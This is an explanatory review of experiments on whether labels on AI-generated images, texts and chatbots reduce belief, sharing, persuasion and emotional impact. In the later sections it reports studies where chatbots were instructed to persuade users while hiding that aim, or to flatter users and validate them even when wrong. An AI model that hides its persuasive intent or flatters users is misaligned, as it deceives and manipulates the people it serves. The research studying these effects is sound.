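# Do labels on AI-generated content reduce belief and emotional impact?

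## What is an AI label, and what is it meant to change?

An AI label is a notice telling viewers that someone used artificial intelligence (AI) to make or alter an image, a video, a recording or a text. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac et al., 2026) catalogued platform labels in August 2026 and found "Made with AI" on X, "Contains AI-generated media" on TikTok, "AI info" on Instagram and "AI" on YouTube. The European Union, China and California also require some disclosure by law. The hope is that these measures will not only inform viewers but also lead them to believe synthetic content less, and perhaps to feel less about it and share it less often. Researchers have tested this mainly in online experiments, and the results depend a good deal on which label they tested and which reaction they measured.

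### Kinds of notice

A process-based label describes how content was made. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) tested one headed "AI-Generated", placed under social media posts. A harm-based label concerns the risk of deception, whatever tool made the content. The same team tested one that read "False" and referred to a review by independent fact-checkers, and another that warned that an image "could mislead people".

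A platform can attach a process-based label by reading a signal in the file, without anyone judging whether the post is true, whereas a harm-based label needs someone to check the claim. The two kinds of label also have different goals. Process-based labels go on a lot of harmless material, so, as Wittenberg and colleagues point out, a platform might want them to inform viewers without discouraging sharing. Reducing sharing is much of the purpose of a label on misinformation.

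Some notices are visible watermarks, which are marks in the content itself, such as the small sign that Google's Gemini models leave in the bottom-right corner of an image. Of the 31 posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues found with a visible AI mark in the image, 14 had only the Gemini sign, which an average user may well not recognise. Other watermarks are patterns in the pixels that only software can read, so they make no difference to viewers unless a platform detects them and adds a label.

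A provenance badge is an icon that opens a record of where a file came from and how people edited it. Many such records follow C2PA, a technical standard under which an AI tool or camera writes its name, the author and the editing history into the file with a cryptographic signature. A screenshot of the file does not keep this record. The record can also help confirm that footage is real. YouTube, for example, displays the text "Captured with a camera" in a video's description when the C2PA data confirm it.

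Warnings about deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered recordings that falsely appear to show something real) can be generic or specific to one video. Only a specific warning gives viewers a reason to treat that video differently from others. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) used both kinds in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. The generic warning read "Please be aware of the existence of deepfake videos", while the specific one said "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video".

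### "AI-generated" and "false" are different claims

The label "AI-generated" describes how a picture was made, not whether the claim posted with it is true. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) varied the two independently. They showed people 24 posts, six for each combination of a true or false claim with a human-made or AI-generated image.

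| | Human-made image | AI-generated image |
|---|---|---|
| **True claim** | Eastern quolls, an Australian marsupial, glow under ultraviolet light | Rubbish fills the streets of Paris after a three-week strike by collectors |
| **False claim** | Fire has consumed Sean Combs's mansion in California (the photograph shows a fire from 2014) | Hurricane Milton has flooded Disneyland |

An AI label on the Paris picture would be correct even though the strike happened. The photograph of the fire would correctly carry no AI label, but anyone who took the missing label to mean the photograph could be trusted would be deceived.

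The study took AI images from false posts and rewrote the captions to make them true, because fact-checking sites did not have enough true stories with AI pictures. This shortage is weak evidence of how common the combination is elsewhere, since fact-checkers mostly look at posts that somebody already suspects.

A viewer who learns that a picture is synthetic should stop treating it as evidence and believe only what the caption, its source and general knowledge support without it. Losing that evidence makes the claim uncertain but does not show that it is false. Clark and Lewandowsky allowed for this uncertainty by labelling the midpoint of their guilt scale "impossible to say". Some notices deliberately combine disclosure of AI origin with a warning that the content may be false. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026)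 warned viewers that a video had been flagged as a deepfake "and therefore the content is likely to be false". A drop in belief after that warning cannot be attributed to the disclosure of AI origin alone.

### From noticing to acting

Sekwenz (2026) argues in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* that a label's value depends on whether users notice it, understand it and interpret it appropriately. For a label to protect viewers, they must also believe it, discount the content, and then feel or act differently.

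People may not notice a label even when it is on the screen. Wittenberg and colleagues showed each participant a single post with a small banner under the image, and some participants said afterwards that they had missed the banner at first glance. Instagram and YouTube put some labels only in the post's description, one or two clicks away. In Rijsbosch and colleagues' sample, 60% of Instagram's AI labels and 82% of YouTube's were directly visible.

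Viewers who notice a label may still misread it. In experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, participants rated the "AI-Generated" label as more helpful than the "False" label for understanding how the content was made. But on average they also found every label at least somewhat helpful for judging whether the content was true, including labels that didn't mention truth.

Viewers also have to believe the label itself, which they usually cannot check. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (2023) reports that warnings did not help people spot the irregularities by looking more closely. Such warnings may therefore depend on trust in whoever issues them, and viewers who think the issuer is politically biased can dismiss them. Labels that creators apply to their own posts also depend on social enforcement to be reliable, according to *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), which uses signalling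 theory to class them as conventional signals. Viewers can doubt even accurate labels. Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed one group only correct labelling, then asked questions that somewhat invited suspicion. In that group, 67% reported having noticed unlabelled AI images, and 49% thought some human-made images had been wrongly labelled as AI.

Content may still influence viewers who accept its label. In Clark and Lewandowsky's first experiment, 75 people received the specific warning and then watched a deepfake of a local official admitting to a bribe. Afterwards, 52 of them agreed that the video was a deepfake, but 28 of those 52 still relied on it to conclude that the official was guilty. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, in which information keeps shaping people's judgement after they have accepted that it is false.

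The last step is a change in feeling or behavior. Someone who doesn't treat a picture as evidence can still find it upsetting, or funny enough to send to a friend.

Labels can also have effects that bypass this sequence. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, the generic warning lowered the official's rated guilt from 2.14 to 0.73 on a scale from −3 to +3, although warned viewers considered the video no more likely to be fake than unwarned viewers did. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, note that a source label places an item in a category but gives no evidence about the item itself. A viewer with a low opinion of machine-made things may rate the content lower before examining it. A lower rating under a label therefore does not prove that the label led viewers to reason about the evidence.

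### What the experiments measure

Studies often measure whether people believe the claim. Wittenberg and colleagues, for instance, asked whether Donald Trump had confronted police officers during an arrest in New York. Perceived authenticity is whether people think the item itself, such as a picture, is real. *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) mainly examined this second outcome, in a survey of 877 Germans. The two can differ, as in the Paris example, where a person can be certain that the picture is fake and equally certain that the strike took place.

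Persuasion means a shift in opinion, such as greater support for a policy. Judgement of a person covers questions like whether the official in the video is guilty, or fit to hold a public position. Affect is what people feel about the content or the people in it. Researchers usually measure it by asking them, though Mitrevska and colleagues also recorded the late positive potential, a slow voltage change at the scalp that grows with how much a picture matters to the viewer. To measure sharing, researchers either ask people how likely they would be to share a post or observe what users of a platform do. Wittenberg and colleagues asked people, and expected the answers to correlate with behaviour but warned that they may not reproduce everyday habits.

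A label can change some responses to content without changing others. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) gave British adults a news article about universal basic income, with or without an AI label. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy and people's interest in learning more about the policy, but had no detectable effect on support for the policy or general concern about online misinformation. The accuracy question was about the labeled article itself, while opinions on basic income rest on values and earlier knowledge that a single article barely affects. People also share content for reasons other than accuracy, such as entertainment and personal relevance. Emotions may depend even less on belief, since people cry at films they know are fictional. Evidence that a label reduces belief therefore does not show that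 it reduces distress or anger, which have to be measured separately.

### How to read the results

The study by Wang and colleagues is a good example of the usual design. A computer randomly assigned 3,861 people to different versions of the article. About half saw the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence" and a round icon at the end. The rest, the control group, read the article without them. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so any difference in their answers beyond what chance would produce must come from the label. The researchers also preregistered the study, which means they published their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. This makes it harder to run many comparisons and report only the favourable ones. Labelled readers rated the article 0.163 points less accurate on a five-point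 scale, or about 4% of the scale's range.

Researchers can test whether a label changes anything by comparing people who see the content with the label to people who see it without. To measure how much influence the labelled content still has, they also need a group that never received the content. Clark and Lewandowsky criticised earlier deepfake studies for lacking such a group, and made a control version of their video in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the incriminating words.

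Because studies use different scales, researchers often convert differences into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average. For two groups the result usually goes by the name Cohen's *d*. In Clark and Lewandowsky's first experiment, viewers who had received the specific warning rated the official's guilt at 0.87 on average, on the scale from −3 to +3. The control group averaged −0.40. The gap is 0.87 − (−0.40) = 1.27 points, and the reported *d* is 0.96, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.32 points:

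$$d \approx \frac{1.27}{1.32} \approx 0.96$$

If the answers follow a bell curve, the average warned viewer thought the official guiltier than about 83% of the control group did. By a common rule of thumb, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

The meaning of a *d* depends on which groups it compares. The 0.96 measures how much influence the deepfake kept despite the warning, so a larger value means a less effective warning. Wittenberg and colleagues instead compared labelled with unlabelled posts. In their first experiment, the "AI-Generated" label reduced belief by 0.14 SD, a small shift that would put the average labelled viewer at about the 44th percentile of the unlabelled group.

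Estimates also come with a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. The same label's estimated effect on intended sharing was −0.04 SD, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.08. Because the interval includes zero, the experiment found no reliable change. It also includes a fall of 0.1 SD, so the result does not show that the label has no effect.

Participants may also answer as they think the researcher wants, a problem psychologists call demand characteristics. A label strongly hints at the study's purpose. This could exaggerate an effect if people report disbelief to show that they read the label, or hide one if they suspect that the warning is a trick. Wittenberg and colleagues put unrelated tasks between the post and the questions about belief. Spearing and colleagues asked for ratings of guilt after five distractor questions, including one about how well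 the police had handled the case. Mitrevska and colleagues recorded brain activity and eye movements while each face was on the screen, because later self-reports cannot show whether a label changed what people saw or what they were willing to say.

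## Do labels lower belief in false posts and the wish to share them?

Labels usually lower belief in false posts slightly. They have even less effect on whether people say they would share the posts, and a plain "AI-generated" label has almost none. The most detailed evidence comes from two preregistered experiments in which Wittenberg and colleagues surveyed 7,579 Americans in October and December 2023.

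### Belief in misleading AI images

Each participant saw one post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. One such image was posted with the claim that Joe Biden had converted to Buddhism. The team used 14 posts in the first experiment and 29 in the second, so the results don't depend on one striking picture. Participants first said how likely they were to share the post, like it, comment on it or look for more information. After some unrelated tasks, they rated their belief in the claim on a five-point scale.

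The first experiment divided 3,223 people into five groups. One group saw the post without a label, and the other four saw it with a label headed "AI-Generated", "Artificial", "Manipulated" or "False". Taken together, the four labels lowered belief by 0.21 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.29. "AI-Generated" lowered it by 0.14 SD, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. The gap between "AI-Generated" and "Manipulated" was statistically significant, but the gap between "AI-Generated" and "False" could be due to chance.

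These labels differed in several ways at once, so in the second experiment, with 4,356 new participants, the team varied two parts of the label separately. The first part said that the image was "edited or digitally altered", said that it was "generated using artificial intelligence", or was left out. The second part said that the image "could mislead people" or was left out. This gave six versions, including one with no label.

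The five labels together lowered belief in the claim by 0.25 standard deviations (SD) and the credibility of the image itself by 0.34 SD. The table shows the change in belief for each version, in SD. The team published the values for the two combined labels. The other three are approximate and were derived from the average effects the team reported.

| Statement about how the image was made | No warning | With "could mislead people" |
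|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (no label) | −0.21 |
| "Edited or digitally altered" | −0.17 | −0.28 |
| "Generated using artificial intelligence" | −0.23 | −0.34 |

The label that combined AI origin with the warning had the largest effect, but it was smaller than the two separate effects added together:

$$-0.23 + (-0.21) = -0.44, \quad \text{but the combined label gave } -0.34$$

The difference of 0.10 SD is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one statement depends on whether the other is present. There are two likely reasons for it. One is that the statements overlap in what they suggest, since many people already take "AI-generated" as a hint that a post is untrue. The other is that belief can only fall so far. Someone who stops believing the Buddhism story after reading that the picture is AI-generated can't believe it any less after reading that it could mislead. The experiment did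 not test these explanations against each other.

For belief in the claim, the confidence interval for this interaction runs from −0.04 to 0.25, so the two effects may simply add up. It is clearer that the combined effect is smaller than the sum for the credibility of the image, where the interaction was 0.19 SD (interval 0.05 to 0.33). This makes sense, because a viewer who knows that AI generated a picture learns little more from a warning that it could mislead.

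### What a quarter of a standard deviation means

Suppose that answers on the five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.2 points. A fall of 0.25 SD is then 0.3 points, the same as if three in ten viewers moved down one point and the rest didn't move. If belief follows a bell curve, the average person who saw a label would be at about the 40th percentile of those who saw none. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who saw the label would believe the post less about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if labels had no effect.

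The number of people who change their minds also depends on how many believed the post to begin with. If half of viewers would believe an unlabelled post, a shift of 0.25 SD brings that down to about 40%. If only 18% would believe it, the same shift brings it down to about 12%.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues provide a real example of the second situation, because they asked 1,354 people in the United States and the EU for yes-or-no answers. Participants believed false claims with AI images 17.9% of the time when the image had no label and 15.1% of the time when it had one, a difference of about 0.11 SD. If a million similar people saw such a post, a label would reduce the number who believed it by about 28,000, to about 151,000. Labels had no detectable effect on participants' confidence in their answers.

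These averages include people who never noticed the label. If a third of participants in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments overlooked the banner, for instance, the effect on those who read it would be one and a half times the published figure. A more prominent label might then have a larger average effect. Wittenberg and colleagues expect that even more people would miss a small banner on a real feed, where posts compete for attention.

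### Sharing, liking and commenting

The labels had weaker effects on what people said they would do with the post. The table gives these effects in standard deviations, and asterisks mark changes that were statistically significant before any correction for the number of comparisons.

| | All labels, first experiment | All labels, second experiment | AI label alone, first experiment | AI label alone, second experiment |
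|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | −0.15* | −0.11* | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Like or favourite | −0.17* | −0.09* | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Comment or reply | −0.07 | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Look for more information | −0.11* | −0.08* | −0.03 | −0.02 |

The plain AI label did not significantly change any of the four intentions in either experiment. Averaging its two effects on sharing gives about −0.06 SD, with an interval from roughly −0.14 to 0.02. The label may therefore reduce sharing slightly, but a large reduction is unlikely. Gamage and colleagues had earlier compared ten label designs, as summarised by Höltervennhoff and colleagues. All ten led people to think that AI had made or edited the content, but none changed how much they engaged with it.

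The label changed sharing less than belief, likely because people share pictures for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Fading memory of the label cannot explain the difference. Participants answered the sharing question first, so fading should have made the effect on belief smaller than the effect on sharing.

In the first experiment, the three labels that did not mention AI all lowered sharing, liking and the wish to look for more information. Wittenberg and colleagues conclude that harm-based or combined labels may work better for AI misinformation than process-based labels. That advice rests mostly on the first experiment, because in the second the effects on engagement were smaller and varied less between labels, and many were no longer significant after the team corrected for the number of comparisons.

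The results also may not carry over to the false posts that people find most upsetting. To protect participants, Wittenberg and colleagues left out images about active international conflicts, serious accusations of personal misconduct and anything else that might be especially persuasive or harm viewers' well-being. They disclose that two members of the team had received research funding from Google, one of them from Meta as well, and that the first author joined Meta after the research. The team published its data, so others can check the results.

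### A news article on basic income

Wang and colleagues tested a label on an article about basic income that wasn't misinformation. They laid it out like a BBC News page and based it on a trial in Wales that paid 500 people £1,600 a month. Their participants came from a panel that recruits people through randomly chosen British addresses, so the results can be generalised to the whole population more safely than results from volunteers who sign up to survey sites.

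The label's effect on perceived accuracy was 0.163 points, or about 0.18 SD judging by the reported standard errors. This is close to the effect Wittenberg and colleagues found for AI images. Interest in learning more about basic income fell by 0.096 points on a four-point scale, about 3% of the scale's range.

Support for the policy fell by 0.022 points on a five-point scale, with an interval from about −0.11 to 0.07. Concern about misinformation in online news fell by 0.014 points, with a similar interval. The sample was large enough to rule out all but very small effects. This is some evidence that a single exposure to a label on one article does not make readers distrust the news in general.

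Wang and colleagues attribute the stable support to settled political views, but their own data complicate this explanation. Half of the participants read a version that only praised basic income, under the headline "A Brighter Future for All in the UK", while the others read a version that gave both sides. Support for the policy was 0.31 points higher among those who read the one-sided version, so what the article said could change opinions. Readers who saw the label trusted the article less, but the label did not noticeably reduce this difference in support.

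### Weak and null results from China and the Netherlands

Earlier work in China found no average effect on belief. Li and Yang (2024), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy*, asked 800 people to read four texts on health and food: a true news item, a false news item, a true advertisement, and a false advertisement. Half saw all four texts with a yellow warning sign and the words "Content generated by AI", and the other half saw them without the label.

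Participants could tell true texts from false ones fairly well, but the label made almost no difference to their accuracy ratings. On a seven-point scale, the false news items averaged 4.640 with the label and 4.638 without it, and the false advertisements averaged 3.718 with it and 3.695 without. For the false news items, the data are hard to reconcile with a fall in ratings of more than about 0.14 SD, so an effect as large as the 0.21 SD in the first American experiment is unlikely.

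People were slightly less willing to share true texts when they were labeled, but slightly more willing to share labeled false news, where the average rose from 4.253 to 4.478. Li and Yang report a significant interaction between the label and the truth of the text. One of their tables attaches the same statistic to a different pair of factors, but the averages fit the interaction described in the body of the paper. The interaction explains less than 1% of the variation in answers, and the rise for false news was not significant by itself.

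Li and Yang describe the assignment to groups as random, but they recruited the entire labelled group before they began recruiting the control group. This weakens the comparison, because people who sign up at different times can differ in ways that have nothing to do with labels. The sample was also unusual because 92% of participants had at least an undergraduate education.

A smaller experiment by Li, Yang and Yu (*Nudging Perceived Credibility*, 236 participants) likewise found no significant average effect of labels on credibility. The effect varied with people's prior experience, so people may have reacted differently to the labels even if the average effect was near zero. An experiment this small could also easily miss a change of 0.2 SD.

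A null result from the Netherlands is more surprising because the posts were false, their images were AI-generated and the label was strongly worded. In *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*, Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2025) showed each of 1,018 Dutch adults one of ten such posts about climate change or immigration. One image showed the Frisian Islands under water. The label, headed "Made with AI", stated that AI had created the photo and that "The claim in this post is misleading". Two other groups saw the same message attributed to fact-checkers or to other users of the platform.

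Average belief was 3.07 on a seven-point scale without a label, 2.84 with the AI label, 2.76 with the fact-checkers' label and 2.69 with the users' note. The differences were not statistically significant, but Weikmann and colleagues' conclusion that labels were ineffective overall is too strong. All three labels lowered average belief, and the 0.23-point fall with the AI label is about 0.12 SD, close to the smallest effects in the other studies of AI images. With only about 250 people in each group, the experiment had little chance of detecting a change that small. The results do suggest that the AI label's effect was smaller than the 0.34 SD that Wittenberg and colleagues found for their combined label.

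The users' note lowered belief in the immigration posts from 3.31 to 2.56, a reliable difference of 0.37 SD, but none of the labels significantly changed belief in the climate change posts. Some of these posts were partly true (the Netherlands has had forest fires, for example), so viewers may have had less to correct.

### What could explain the differences?

Much of the apparent disagreement between studies disappears when their results are put on a common scale. The table shows how labels that mention AI affect belief in a claim or the perceived accuracy of a text. The last four values are approximate conversions from the published averages, percentages and standard errors.

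| Study | Content | Change (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Wittenberg and colleagues, first experiment | False posts with AI images | −0.14 |
| Wittenberg and colleagues, second experiment | False posts with AI images | −0.23 |
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | False posts with AI images | −0.11 |
| Weikmann and colleagues | False posts with AI images | −0.12 |
| Wang and colleagues | News article on basic income | −0.18 |
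| Li and Yang | False health texts | 0.01 |

Five of the six estimates lie between −0.11 and −0.23, and with samples of this size, chance alone could explain the differences among them. The Chinese estimate falls outside this range, and other experiments on text suggest that this isn't due to chance. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports that labels on policy messages changed neither judgements of accuracy nor intentions to share among 1,601 Americans, although 92% of those who saw an authorship label believed it.

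The difference between images and text may matter because a picture can look like evidence, and a label takes that away. A paragraph about health doesn't provide that kind of evidence, so readers can still judge it by whether it sounds plausible. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, a misleading text about economics influenced people whether it was attributed to a human or to AI. But the label on the basic-income article, which was also text, did lower perceived accuracy, so format cannot be the whole explanation.

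Wittenberg and colleagues used only misleading posts, so their study could not show whether labels helped people judge claims better or merely made them distrust anything with a label. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labels also lower belief in true claims with AI images. Li and Yang put the same label on true and false texts, so it could not help readers tell them apart. Lin and Zhang, who tested science posts on 433 people, found that disclosing AI use reduced the credibility of correct posts but not of false ones.

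There is little sign that country matters within the West. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found no difference between their American and European participants that survived correction for multiple comparisons. China might be different, but the experiments by Li and Yang's team used text, so nobody can separate the effect of country from that of format. Familiarity with labels could also explain a difference. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, told creators to label AI content in 2023, and participants a year later may have been used to such notices.

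The evidence on wording is better because Wittenberg and colleagues varied it within the same experiments, but the results are inconsistent. In the first experiment, "Manipulated" lowered belief more than "AI-Generated" did. In the second, the AI statement alone worked about as well as the warning that an image "could mislead people". Viewers may react more to a flat assertion that something is wrong than to a statement that it might be, although the Dutch label was also a flat assertion and its estimated effect was among the smallest.

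A label's effect may also depend on how new AI seems to people. Wang and colleagues first gave half of their participants a short, neutral text explaining that generative AI can produce human-like writing and that news media had begun to use it. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.24 points among people who had not read this text, but by only about 0.08 among those who had. The team had expected the opposite, and suggests that the explanation made AI seem more normal and the label less surprising. If so, the same label may lower belief less as people get used to generative AI. Weikmann and colleagues, however, raise the possibility that AI labels could become more effective as they become more common.

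## Do labelled arguments and advice persuade less?

A plain AI label has little effect on how much an argument changes people's opinions or on whether they follow advice. Similarly, the label on the basic-income article lowered its perceived accuracy but not readers' support for the policy. Warnings that reveal a motive have reduced persuasion more in several experiments. Whether the plain label has failed depends on how readers should treat an argument once they know a machine wrote it.

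### Four policy messages

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* is the most direct test. In July 2024, Gallegos and colleagues gave each participant a message of about 100 words written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The message argued that geoengineering is too risky to consider, that importing drugs endangers safety, that colleges should pay athletes salaries, or that social media platforms should be liable for harmful posts. Few Americans hold firm views on these topics, so the messages had a good chance of persuading them. Each message cited two sources of data and quoted an expert. The one on athletes put the market value of an average college football player at $178,000 a year. The team corrected factual errors in the messages by hand.

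One group read that the text came from "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", another read that a human policy expert had written it, and the rest read nothing about the author. In the AI group, 94.6% passed a check on whether they believed the label, compared with 89.3% in the human expert group. Participants also passed if they hadn't wondered about the author before being asked.

Support rose by 9.74 points on average on a scale from 0 to 100, and by similar amounts in every group.

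| Stated author | Rise in support (points) |
|---|---|
| Expert AI model | 9.44 |
| Human policy expert | 10.73 |
| None | 9.35 |

After adjustment for topic and starting opinion, the AI label changed support by 0.11 points relative to no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The data rule out a label that removes more than about a fifth of the persuasion (1.73 ÷ 9.35 ≈ 0.19), but not one that removes a tenth. Compared with the human label, the AI label changed support by −1.04 points (−2.89 to 0.80), so a loss of about a quarter of the persuasion remains possible. The team chose the sample size to give an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between these two labels. The comparison with no label matters more for judging a disclosure law, because human writing would normally carry no label.

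The word "expert" in the label "expert AI model" may have offset some distrust, and real labels rarely call the model an expert. Older participants did react to the AI label, and their views moved 3.13 points less under it than under the human one (interval 0.46 to 5.80).

The average result is consistent with Huang and Wang's meta-analysis of 121 experiments with 53,977 people, summarised in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* AI and human communicators changed attitudes and behaviour equally well, but AI was less effective at changing people's intentions.

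### Disclosing the motive

Chatbots can answer objections, so they might persuade in ways that a fixed message cannot. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults each talk to a chatbot about one of 60 policies. It was told to argue for the policy with facts and evidence, and to hide that aim. One group saw no label. Another saw the European Commission's "AI generated" badge on a card before the chat, and a banner throughout it. For a third group, the card also said that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion", named the position it would argue for and reproduced its instructions, including the one to hide its aim.

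Opinions moved by 12.6 points without a label, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the fuller disclosure. The adjusted effect of the AI label was 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08. Even a two-point fall, near the lower end of that interval, would be about 0.07 SD, which is smaller than the smallest fall in belief in the experiments on false posts with AI images (0.11 SD).

Participants noticed the label, since 97.8% recalled it afterwards. But 98–99% of every group, including the one without a label, said they had talked to an AI chatbot, so the label gave them no new information. The result may therefore not apply to posts and articles when readers cannot guess who wrote them. Gallegos and colleagues partly fill this gap, because only 31% of their readers who saw no label thought AI had written the message.

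The fuller disclosure cut persuasion by 6.83 points compared with the AI label alone (interval 4.40 to 9.26). People who saw it made more counterarguments in their heads and found the conversation more manipulative, but they weren't significantly angrier. They also favoured stronger penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot. The disclosure combined the aim, the method and the order to conceal, so the result doesn't show which of them reduced persuasion. Learning that a chatbot has orders to hide something may be enough to make people wary.

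A more general warning also reduced persuasion. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told people that language models can have "motives beyond just providing accurate information" and may emphasise one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, this warning reduced the change in opinion by 48% (interval 37% to 59%). Also telling people which side the chatbot would take had no detectable further effect. Trust in generative AI fell by only 0.83 points out of 100, which could be due to chance.

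The one-half figure depends on the averaging method. When shifts are averaged in points rather than percentages, the warning removed 2.06 points, and the average shift without a warning was 8.42, which suggests a reduction nearer a quarter. The chatbots also mostly argued against each person's starting view. People with extreme answers tend to give milder ones when asked again, so some of that 8.42-point shift may not have been persuasion. It is clearer that the warning reduced persuasion than by how much. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* likewise reports that people warned about a chatbot's political bias found it less persuasive, by 0.31 SD for the stronger version of the warning.

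### Microtargeted advertisements

Clark and Lewandowsky cite an apparent counterexample as a sign that transparency is not enough. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) showed people political ads that either matched or did not match their openness to experience, a personality trait. Some of the matching ads carried a popup warning that the text seemed "written in a style tailored to appeal to you" and was probably the result of psychological microtargeting. These were real Facebook ads, so the warning was about targeting, not AI authorship.

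Participants rated each advertisement's persuasiveness on a five-point scale. The table compares the advantage of matching advertisements with the drop in ratings when the popup was shown.

| Experiment | Participants | Advantage of matching (points) | Fall with popup (points) | Share of advantage removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 0.215 | 0.026 | 12% |
| 2a | 432 | 0.149 | 0.033 | 22% |
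| 2b | 669 | 0.171 | 0.063 | 37% |

Only the last decrease was statistically significant. Carrella and colleagues call the popup's effect practically equivalent to zero, but they treated any effect smaller than 0.126 points as negligible, and a decrease of that size would remove more than half of the advantage of targeting in all three experiments. The data do support the narrower claim in the paper's title, that warnings fail to eliminate the advantage.

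The team measured how persuasive people found the advertisements, not whether their opinions changed. Some participants may have taken the popup as a recommendation, since it told them the content suited their personality.

### Moral advice and flattery

The other study that Clark and Lewandowsky cite, *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (2023), is about advice. In December 2022, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got answers on both sides. They showed Americans one of these answers, attributed to either ChatGPT or "a moral advisor", and then asked them to judge a dilemma in which a runaway trolley would kill five people. In one version, a person could divert the trolley onto a track where it would kill one person instead. In the other, the only way to stop it was to push a stranger off a bridge.

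The advice swayed people in both versions, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. It seemed to sway them somewhat less in the bridge version when it was attributed to ChatGPT, although the difference fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.054). The track version showed no sign of a difference. Yet 80% of participants said they would have judged the same way without advice.

Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could later name both the adviser and the advice. Dropping so many people after random assignment can make the groups differ in ways other than the label. However, a later study of 1,925 people supports the main result. In *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) found that ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's, although it had little influence on some decisions, particularly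 those based on negative emotions.

Advice about a user's own life is harder for outsiders to judge. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with users even when they are wrong. In the experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives, such as one about excluding somebody, over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the model to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and morally acceptable.

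The chat had either no banner above it or one of three. The plainest read "This chatbot is AI, not human". A stronger one warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the strongest added that this harms relationships and well-being. The table shows the effects relative to no banner, in standard deviations, with 95% intervals for the last two outcomes.

| Outcome | Plain AI label | Warning of flattery | Warning of flattery and harm |
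|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | no reliable change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived objectivity | no reliable change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | no reliable change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling understood and cared for | no reliable change | no reliable change | no reliable change |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
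| Willingness to repair the conflict | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The strongest warning lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity by 0.11 SD and users' belief that they were in the right by 0.09 SD. Only the first result was statistically significant, and Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change what users think of the chatbot without reducing its influence. However, the two estimates are almost the same size, so the contrast is less sharp than this conclusion suggests. One explanation they offer for the chatbot's continued influence is that flattery works by making people feel understood, which the banners did not change.

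The team had decided in advance that an improvement of 0.15 SD would be worthwhile, and several of the intervals include an improvement of that size. Because every participant talked to the flattering chatbot and none to a neutral one, the experiment also cannot measure what share of the flattery's influence each banner removed. The evidence against a large benefit is still good, especially for willingness to repair the conflict, where the strongest warning had an estimated effect of almost zero.

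### Health messages as an exception

Labels have weakened persuasion in some experiments on health. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot argued against COVID-19 conspiracy theories that participants believed. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points out of 100 when people knew they were talking to AI, and by 5.88 points more when they thought their partner was human. The human label seemed to strengthen the effect by making the partner appear more neutral.

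The experiment measured how much more persuasive a chatbot is when it poses as a person. It had no unlabelled conversation, so it couldn't measure how much an AI label reduces persuasion. The team also excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. If doubters were harder to persuade, removing them from only one group would exaggerate the difference. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method with a wider range of conspiracy theories and found no difference between AI and human labels.

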